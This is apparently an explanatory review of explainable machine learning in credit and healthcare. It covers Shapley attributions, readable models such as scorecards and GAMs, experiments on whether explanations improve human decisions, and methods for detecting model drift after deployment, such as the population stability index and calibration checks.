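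Some of these results support the argument more strongly than others. Two models can reach the same decision in different ways, and their explanations should then differ. The diabetes example shows that an organisation can choose between equally good models, but it could still explain the chosen one accurately. The breast cancer example is a more serious problem for judging a model by its explanations.

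Much of the remaining freedom comes from choices a regulator could make in advance. Once the model, reference, scale and way of filling in missing features are fixed, the Shapley shares are fixed too. The statement that debt contributed 0.13 is then either true or false, and anyone with access to the model can check it. US rules don't fix these choices, although *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that a notice meant to discourage discrimination has to reflect the real grounds of the decision. With a fixed method, a lender could no longer search for the most convenient reference after a complaint, though somebody would still have to defend the regulator's choice of reference.

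Bordt and colleagues also object that an examiner who can run the model doesn't need the lender's explanation, and would do better to test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women. This is convincing when the examiner already suspects a particular problem. Attributions can still suggest what to look for, as LIME did when it revealed that a text classifier relied on message headers.

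A lender with 100 true counterfactuals to choose from can also leave out the embarrassing ones, as in the example of the woman whose bank didn't mention her sex. A developer can even build a model whose explanations hide a prohibited factor that affects its decisions. If the bank's model uses sex directly, an examiner could find the omission by changing only that entry in the woman's application and running the model again.

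## Can a readable model replace an opaque one?

If the bank's model were a short list of points, an examiner could read the list to see whether the model uses sex. Some researchers argue that banks, courts and hospitals should use readable models for important decisions, which would avoid most of the problems with post hoc explanations. The main objection is that readable models may predict less accurately.

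### Points, rules and curves

A scorecard adds up points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows one that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Its five items include being 18 to 24 on release (one point) and being 40 or over (minus one). A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%. Doctors have written hundreds of scorecards by hand, but software chose the items and points in this one by searching for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that fitted past records, with a penalty for every extra item.

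A rule list is a series of conditions, and the first one that applies decides the case. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The software that wrote this list minimises:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

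When λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A single rule reproduces every decision of the loan model by refusing anyone with both high debt and late payments and approving everyone else. But the rule contains no probabilities, so the lender would need a new rule if it lowered its cut-off to 0.17.

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

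g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first feature's curve at this person's value. The function g sets the scale, usually log odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression, the traditional method in lending, is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. People can read a GAM by looking at one chart per feature.

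Newer GAMs build their curves from small decision trees, each using only one feature. In a technique called boosting, each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. All the trees for age add up to one age curve, however many there are. These curves can include sudden steps that the smoother curves of older GAMs miss.

Lenders can also constrain an otherwise opaque model, for example so that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. If the model is built from decision trees, the software rejects any split that would break this rule while building each tree. But nobody can read the size of debt's effect from thousands of trees.

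### What the loan model needs

An additive model that fits the first three rows of the loan table will get the fourth wrong. It gives the refused applicant 0.24 if it adds probabilities, or 0.27 if it adds log odds, but the correct figure is 0.34. Adding a term f₁₂(x₁, x₂) that depends on debt and late payments together corrects this by supplying the missing amount when an applicant has both.

Adding interactions between pairs of features makes the model harder to read. A clerk can't say how high debt affects the prediction without checking for late payments, and a pair of features that take many values needs a heat map instead of a curve. There are also many possible pairs. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a model with 46 features, which form 1,035 pairs. Their software fitted the single-feature curves first, then looked for pairs that explained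 the remaining errors, and kept ten. It didn't look for interactions among three or more features.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues' model came out of a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a readable, rule-based model trained on the same kind of data contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

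Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that relied on this pattern might have sent such patients home without that care.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression, although it was much less accurate on one of the datasets, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.86 for the neural network. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

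Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a boosted generalized additive model with pairwise interactions on 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. An odd shape in the heart rate curve led the team to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had entered zero when they didn't measure the heart rate or assumed it was normal.

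Doctors can repair the GAM by setting its asthma term to zero or redrawing it, without changing the other terms. But zero is still too low, because asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous, and doctors can't tell from the records how much more. Readers also need some medical knowledge to notice the error. A post hoc method might well have drawn attention to asthma too, but with the GAM, doctors can check every effect in the model for similar errors.

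### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be false. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. A second model could imitate it quite accurately by using race, and a defendant would then be wrongly told that the original model predicted an arrest "because you are black". Rudin prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions".

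This argument works best against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. It applies less to a partial explanation such as "If your debt had been low, we would have approved you," which leaves out most of the loan model but is exactly true.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy requires opacity. She limits this claim mostly to structured data (tables of meaningful features such as debts and missed payments), where she says complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. She gives two reasons. The first is that people who can read a model can find and fix faults in their data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. The second is that when data is limited, many different models usually fit it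 about equally well, and at least one of them is probably readable. Rudin presents this second reason as a theory that still needs support.

Rudin's best-known example is weak evidence that readable models can replace complex ones. The three-rule list predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 facts about each person. But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin herself thinks it would otherwise be readable. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models did just as well on the contest data, and an additive model she had helped build won a prize.

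### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

Evite and colleagues write that financial institutions typically find their most accurate models the least transparent. But they also cite work by Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas (2023) in which some readable finance models lost little performance.

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, has compared models on real credit records in two studies. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) used records of people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) used accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. Both studies used XGBoost, the decision-tree program, for the opaque model. The table also includes Caruana and colleagues' two hospital datasets, with the best opaque model they trained on each.

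| Data | Readable model | AUC | Opaque model | AUC | Opaque model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reports, 2011–12 | Logistic regression | 0.820 | XGBoost | 0.871 | 0.051 |
| Credit reports, 2018–19 | Logistic regression | 0.8653 | XGBoost | 0.8831 | 0.0178 |
| Credit score and bank account records, 2018–19 | Logistic regression | 0.8704 | XGBoost | 0.8723 | 0.0019 |
| Deaths from pneumonia | GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | LogitBoost | 0.8493 | −0.0083 |
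| Return to hospital within 30 days | GAM with pairs | 0.7833 | LogitBoost | 0.7835 | 0.0002 |

The largest gap, 0.051, overstates how much worse readable models perform, because Blattner and colleagues gave logistic regression 44 features and XGBoost 652. A small neural network with the same 44 features scored only 0.802, so opacity alone didn't help. Technology companies built six models on this data, which scored between 0.844 and 0.871. One used only 20 features and a method designed to be readable. In another, 187 of the 192 features could each move the prediction in only one direction. Blattner and colleagues don't say which model got which score, but both of these scored within 0.027 of the best of the six.

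In Zhao and Cochran's study, XGBoost could again use many more features. Its lead almost disappeared when both methods started from a traditional credit score and bank account records, probably because the score already condensed the credit report into one good feature. But XGBoost did better still, at 0.8854, when it had the full credit report as well as the bank records.

Neither study included a boosted GAM. On the hospital data, the GAM with pairs beat logistic regression by 0.014 for pneumonia and 0.031 for readmission. A similar improvement on credit reports would close most of the 0.018 gap, but somebody would have to test this. The hospital results are also from 2015, so they provide little evidence of how a GAM would compare with today's best opaque models.

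Even a gap of 0.018 can affect many people. Zhao and Cochran simulated a cautious lender that accepts a default risk of up to 3%. The lender approved 65.2% of applicants with logistic regression and 67.7% with XGBoost, or 25 more in every thousand. With XGBoost, it also approved at least 9% fewer of the people who went on to default. They estimate that an increase of about this size across the United States would mean roughly two million more credit card accounts, based on the number opened in 2023. For lenders that accept higher risks, the increase in approvals shrank or became a decrease, but XGBoost screened out even more of the future defaulters.

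Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This figure would be needed if supervisors adopted Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' proposal to allow some hard-to-explain models that perform significantly better than simpler ones. Supervisors would still have to decide whether 25 more approvals per thousand is significant.

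Readable models can also be expensive to build, since they take skilled analysts and sometimes a lot of computing. And a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to sell a model that its customers could copy onto a sheet of paper.

### Scans, free text and very long models

All of these comparisons used tables of features. A scorecard for the pixels in a scan would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has stored. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The user can see which parts the network matched, and those matches determine the answer. But the network learns its own measure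 of similarity, so the user can't tell whether it matched two heads by their shape or by their colour.

People can also describe the image first. The pneumonia data included findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung, as ordinary features. This keeps the model readable, but it takes staff time and leaves out anything in the image that nobody thought to record.

Models built from tables can also be too long to read. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could go through in an afternoon, but their readmission model has 4,456. They concede that experts can't examine that many carefully, and suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk. For one patient, the top four terms were the number of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last six and in the last three. These counts overlap, and a lender's letter that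 lists overdue payments three times has the same problem.

These contributions are exact, because the model adds them up to make its prediction. But a doctor who sees six terms out of 4,456 still depends on how the software picked them. The software also shifts every curve so that its average is zero, so each contribution compares the patient with the average. A lender using a GAM therefore still has to decide whom to compare a refused applicant with.

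Rudin suggests another way to keep explanations short. A lender could use a long set of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal, and show each applicant only one rule that applied to them. Under one of her example rules, the lender would refuse applicants who have at least one recent missed payment and a high percentage of accounts with missed payments. The applicant gets a short, true reason, but if a second rule also applied, they could fix everything mentioned in that reason and still be refused.

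## Do people decide better when shown explanations?

Loan officers and doctors often see an explanation before they decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. Even a short, true explanation can make their decisions worse if it persuades them to accept the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI, and explanations have improved decisions less often than many of the researchers expected.

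### How the experiments work

Researchers ask people to decide cases with known outcomes, such as past loans. Some people work alone, some see the AI's recommendation, and some see the recommendation with an explanation. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of the explanation itself. In other experiments, each person decides twice. In the loan experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants first judged each application on their own, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.

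It matters whether researchers score the cases the AI got right separately from those it got wrong. Suppose loan officers review 100 past applications, and the model gives the right recommendation for 80 of them. Explanations might have this effect:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled (out of 20) | 10 | 6 |
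| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 82 | 82 |

The explanations left the total unchanged, but they made the officers follow the model more often whether or not it was right, so the officers accepted 14 of its mistakes instead of 10. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance. The goal is appropriate reliance, which *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) defines as accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

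An experiment can't detect overreliance if the AI is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so anything that made people follow the advice more often would have raised their scores.

In lending, the outcome also doesn't always show whether the model was wrong. Experimenters will probably count an approval as a mistake if the borrower defaults, even when the model accurately predicted the chance of default.

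People's answers about whether they trusted an explanation or found it clear are easy to collect, but they are poor evidence that people understood the model. Cau and Spano asked 288 people, recruited online, to decide eight loan applications each. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, yet these explanations improved their overall accuracy. A lender that chose explanations by how satisfied customers or staff were with them might have rejected the most useful kind.

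### Readable models and missed mistakes

A readable model should make mistakes easier to catch, because people can follow the calculation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this through four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two or eight features, and saw either its calculation or only its predictions. The two-feature model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. All four versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference between those four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

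People who saw the simple calculation were the best at guessing the model's prediction for an apartment. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version with its calculation hidden. Following the model would have helped, since people with any version did better than those without a model but worse than the model alone.

The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for each bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. This apartment was invented, so it had no true price, but people who saw the calculation also made less accurate estimates for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 new participants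 and prices closer to the US average, confirmed the pattern.

Seeing the simple calculation therefore made people better at predicting the model's output but worse at correcting a large error.

### Teams of people and AI

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in nearly all of these studies, the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%. People could have raised their scores just by agreeing with the AI more often, so the improvement didn't show that they had learned when to trust it.

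Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school admission test. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. On beer reviews, average accuracy was as follows:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
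|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of that answer | 88% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations to a confidence score did not improve their results further. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the loan officer example.

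Better explanations, including some the researchers wrote by hand, didn't solve the problem. On the logic questions, 63% of people who saw one type of handwritten explanation found the AI helpful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

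Whether people or the AI were better at the task did matter. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

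The AI in most of these experiments is now out of date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, though, people gained more from the AI when it gave explanations.

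This is the best pooled evidence in favour of explanations, but it has two weaknesses. First, the experiments that included explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Second, they report the link only for improvements over people working alone, and people can improve on that measure by following a stronger AI more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

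### Doctors, fraud analysts and data scientists

Professionals know more about their cases than people recruited online, so they might make better use of explanations. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

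The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs, so a clinician could have seen that something was wrong. Clinicians who noticed this and ignored the AI should have been about 73% accurate. But according to Healthcare Dive, heat maps reduced the 11.3-point loss by only 2.3 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

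Heat maps did not help neurosurgeons much in one experiment. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

The most relevant recent experiment for banks is in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including two on credit and one of real financial transactions. None of the versions improved participants' performance, but explanations made them more confident in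 their decisions. Standard measures of an explanation's quality, including faithfulness, poorly predicted whether people found it clear.

These results agree with the older experiments, but they leave a gap in the evidence for lenders and insurers. Cau and Spano's participants were not loan officers, and spotting fraud is a different job from deciding whether someone can repay a loan or how much to charge for a policy.

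Data scientists, the main readers of explanations in many organisations, also have trouble with them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. Six used a GAM, with its readable curves, and five used SHAP charts. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a sharp spike in predicted income at that age. Only four people noticed. One person who saw the spike couldn't explain it but still decided that it "makes sense".

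On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was no less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready for use.

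### Why people accept wrong advice

People may treat the existence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. One data scientist in the 2020 study didn't question the SHAP charts because a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Others made up stories to fit the charts. One person who saw the rearranged version still found that it made "actual sense" for a married, college-educated person to have a high income. If people respond to explanations this way, they will find reasons to believe even inaccurate ones.

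Checking an explanation also takes effort. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), 119 people with experience of machine learning answered questions about a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Those who had explanation charts spent about a fifth as long as those without, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers think people stop looking once they find an answer that seems good enough. Suppose someone is asked which change would make the model predict that a 37-year-old passenger died instead of survived. They might raise the age to 70, because the charts show that older passengers were less likely to survive, but this passenger travelled in first class, and the model would still predict survival.

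Interactive tools, which let people explore the model themselves, did not help. They took more mental effort, and people still settled for wrong answers. A loan officer has even more reason to stop early, because accepting a refusal based on "late payments" takes seconds, while checking with another lender whether the payments were late might take half an hour.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who saw the model's calculation corrected it less because they were so busy with the numbers that they overlooked the strange combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. But everyone had first guessed the model's prediction, and people who understood the model had guessed a high price, which may have influenced their own estimate. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers left out the guessing. People who saw the calculation still corrected the model less,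 so the guessing wasn't the whole cause. When a message in red pointed out the unusual combination, this difference essentially disappeared, which fits the idea of information overload.

Finally, an explanation may be true and easy to follow but give people no way to check the model's answer. SHAP gives the same shares whether or not the late payments on file belong to the applicant, so a loan officer can't detect that mistake from them. The name of the other lender and the dates of the payments would be more useful, because the officer could ask the applicant about them.

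The logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. People saw a plausible argument whichever answer the AI chose, so they had to solve the problem themselves to know whether the argument was sound.

### When explanations helped

Explanations are more useful when people can easily recognise the AI's mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong were ones that people usually got right on their own. When the AI was wrong about these reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. The researchers suggest that people saw clear mistakes early on and learned to rely on the AI less. The researchers told them after every review whether they had been right, which made this easier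 to learn.

Some medical studies also report benefits when the AI's advice is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, members of the public read radiology reports. In some cases where both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation led them to the right answer. An explanation can apparently make people reconsider the evidence instead of just accepting the AI's conclusion.

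*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photos of faces, gives tentative evidence of the same effect. When participants saw an explanation, their confidence fell more after a wrong prediction (by 0.154, compared with 0.056 without an explanation) and rose more after a correct one. This is how confidence should change, but the results varied so much between participants that the researchers want a larger study to confirm them.

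In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, counterfactuals increased people's reliance on the AI and reduced their mental effort when its predictions were correct. This is useful if a lender's staff tend to ignore good advice, but it isn't evidence that counterfactuals help people catch bad advice. Feature attributions, the kind of explanation most lenders use for refusal letters, did not improve accuracy compared with the other kinds of assistance.

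The order of work can matter as much as the explanation. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model. They corrected its mistakes about equally well whether or not they could see its calculation. The researchers suggest that organisations ask staff for their own judgement first, warn them about unusual cases, and show a model's workings only on request. For the lender, a warning that an applicant has no credit history would probably be more useful than a perfect explanation of why the model gave that applicant its best score.

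The type of explanation also matters to engineers. In the survey of 197 data scientists, those who used GAM charts answered questions about the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used SHAP charts. When the charts had the wrong feature names, GAM users were more sceptical of the model. The 11 data scientists in the earlier part of that study found fewer than half of the problems on average, but at least one of them found each problem. Several people checking a model separately might therefore find far more problems than one person would.

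### Short tasks and low stakes

Most of these experiments were short, which left participants little time to learn where an AI tends to fail. People judging reviews for Bansal and colleagues spent an average of 13 minutes on the experiment, and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw only three cases from the biased models.

The stakes were also low. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid everyone in an experiment the same amount, so careful estimates earned nothing extra. Bansal and colleagues paid for each correct answer and added a bonus that nobody could earn on the reviews by simply copying the AI. Explanations still didn't help, so weak incentives can't be the only reason for the disappointing results. Clinicians would probably take more care with a real patient than with a description in a survey, but they would also have less time. Some of the studies in the healthcare review found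 that time pressure contributed to overreliance.

AI models may also make mistakes much more often in experiments than at work. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a biased model supplied the predictions for half of the AI-assisted cases. Hospital staff whose AI tool has been right for weeks may be less alert when it is wrong, in which case the experiments underestimate overreliance.

Few studies follow staff who use the same system for months. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) note that their results do not establish how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills. After a year with the same model, a loan officer may have learned which kinds of applicants it gets wrong, or may have lost the habit of assessing applications without it.

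## Why do models get worse after deployment, and how is this detected?

A loan officer's knowledge of a model's mistakes can go out of date, because the applicants, the economy and the lender's records all change while the model keeps the parameters it got in training. The officer can't tell from the scores alone whether they are still right, so the lender has to measure their accuracy.

### Drift in probabilities

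Statisticians describe drift in terms of x, the features of a case, and y, its outcome. For the loan model, P(x) is how common each kind of applicant is, P(y) is how common default is overall, and P(y|x) is the chance that an applicant with features x defaults. The model estimates P(y|x) from old data.

Sometimes only the inputs change. Suppose the lender's 100 applicants earlier included 60 with neither problem, 15 with only high debt, 10 with only late payments and 15 with both, and a recession changes these numbers to 40, 25, 10 and 25. If people in each row of the loan table still default as often as before, P(x) has changed but P(y|x) has not. The lender now refuses 25 applicants instead of 15, but every prediction is still correct. The model is more likely to make errors when the new applicants are of a kind that was rare in the training data, because its estimates for them may have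 been poor from the start.

The frequency of outcomes can also change. Suppose flu rises from 5% to 10% of patients in an emergency department, and flu patients have the same symptoms as before. P(y) has changed but P(x|y) has not. By Bayes' rule:

P(flu | symptoms) / P(no flu | symptoms) = [P(symptoms | flu) / P(symptoms | no flu)] × [P(flu) / P(no flu)]

The last term goes from 5/95 to 10/90, which multiplies every patient's odds of flu by 2.1. Someone whose symptoms used to mean a 20% chance of flu now has a 35% chance, but the model still gives 20%. The model still ranks patients in the right order, because everyone's odds have risen by the same factor.

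In other cases, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. If interest rates rise, people with high debt and no late payments might default 25% of the time instead of 18%. This changes P(y|x) for that row, and the lender keeps approving people whose risk is now above its 0.20 cut-off. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before there was a vaccine, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most people had received one.

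### New codes, new uses and feedback

A model can also fail when the meaning of its inputs changes. In October 2015, US hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes. A model that looked for the old codes would have treated new patients as if they had none of those diagnoses, even though the patients were no different from earlier ones.

Organisations also change how they use a model. A lender might introduce one to decide which applications staff should check first, and later let it refuse people automatically. Its predictions may be just as accurate, but mistakes that a loan officer used to catch now affect applicants.

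The hardest problem to untangle is feedback, where acting on a prediction changes the outcome later used to judge it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) raises this concern about clinicians who respond to a warning by preventing the event. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of deteriorating, and early treatment halves that risk. Only 15 of them deteriorate, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Retraining it on these records could make it underestimate the risk, as the pneumonia models did for patients with asthma. In lending, feedback can make a prediction come true. If a bank cuts the credit limit of a customer it considers risky, the cut may leave them unable to pay their bills.

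### The population stability index

Banks can measure a scorecard's accuracy only after borrowers have had time to repay or default. As *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains, they use stability measures in the meantime to check whether the people they are scoring have changed. A common one is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of people in each score band with the share the bank expected:

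PSI = the sum, over all bands, of (observed share − expected share) × ln(observed share / expected share)

| Score band | Expected | Observed | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(0.30 / 0.30) | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063. By custom, lenders look into values of 0.10 or more, so this one wouldn't trigger an alert.

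Suppose 2% of borrowers in the low-risk band default, 8% in the medium band and 20% in the high-risk band. With the new mix of borrowers, the overall default rate is 9.2%. If the rate doubled in every band, the overall rate would be 18.4%, but the PSI would still be 0.063 because its formula doesn't include outcomes.

The PSI can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the predictions. In the recession example, the PSI across the four scores is 0.18, even though every prediction stayed correct.

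According to the 2023 review, stability measures can give an early warning but have the same weakness. A scorecard for collecting debts may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make people less able to pay. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) reports the same problem with a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile phone company. The share of the model's warnings that were correct fell sharply after the data window moved forward by a month, and neither the PSI nor the amount of missing data explained the drop.

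### Checking predictions against outcomes

Once an organisation knows the outcomes, it can check discrimination, which is how well the model separates people who default from people who don't. The usual measure is the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss serious errors. With the original 60, 15, 10 and 15 applicants, all with known outcomes, the loan model's AUC would be 0.65. If the default rate then doubled in every row, every prediction would be half what it should be, but the AUC would rise to 0.68.

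Calibration checks, which compare predicted risks with observed rates, would expose this error. Validators make the same comparison before a model goes live. One measure is the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, which here would rise from 1 to 2. Another is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 usually means the model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low.

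Which check matters more depends on how the organisation uses the scores. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and applied it unchanged to data from the next six years. Its AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875. But the hospital would have wanted to plan its beds by adding up the predictions, and the average daily error in that total rose from 0.04 to 7.42 beds.

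Results for the whole population can hide problems in subgroups. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% chance of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, and exactly 100 default. The model looks well calibrated. But if 200 of the borrowers are newcomers to the country and 40 of them default, their default rate is 20%, while the rate for the other 800 is 7.5%. The lender will find this difference only if it checks newcomers separately. If there were just 20 newcomers, it couldn't distinguish a real difference from chance.

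### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A loan can take years to default, so recent loans nearly always look better than old ones. Suppose 12% of a lender's five-year loans eventually default, a quarter of them in the first year. A new batch with a 4% default rate after one year is heading for about 16%, because the older loans had reached only 3% at the same age. Comparing the 4% with the 12% would wrongly make the new batch look excellent.

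This correction assumes that new loans default at the same speed as old ones. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) tested that assumption at 13 points in time. Borrowers with credit scores of 720 or more took about 3% to 110% longer to default than those below 660, depending on the date of the analysis. Loans from the financial crisis, when people with high scores defaulted late, dominated the older data. The paper also tested a method designed for delayed outcomes, which typically predicted 0.64 times the true seven-year default rate with logistic regression and 1.13 times with decision trees.

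The meaning of recorded outcomes can also change. During the pandemic, lenders let many customers postpone payments. According to *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (2025), this artificially reduced the number of recorded late payments, and many institutions replaced their advanced scores with simple decision trees. A model that predicted more missed payments than the records showed may have correctly identified customers in difficulty.

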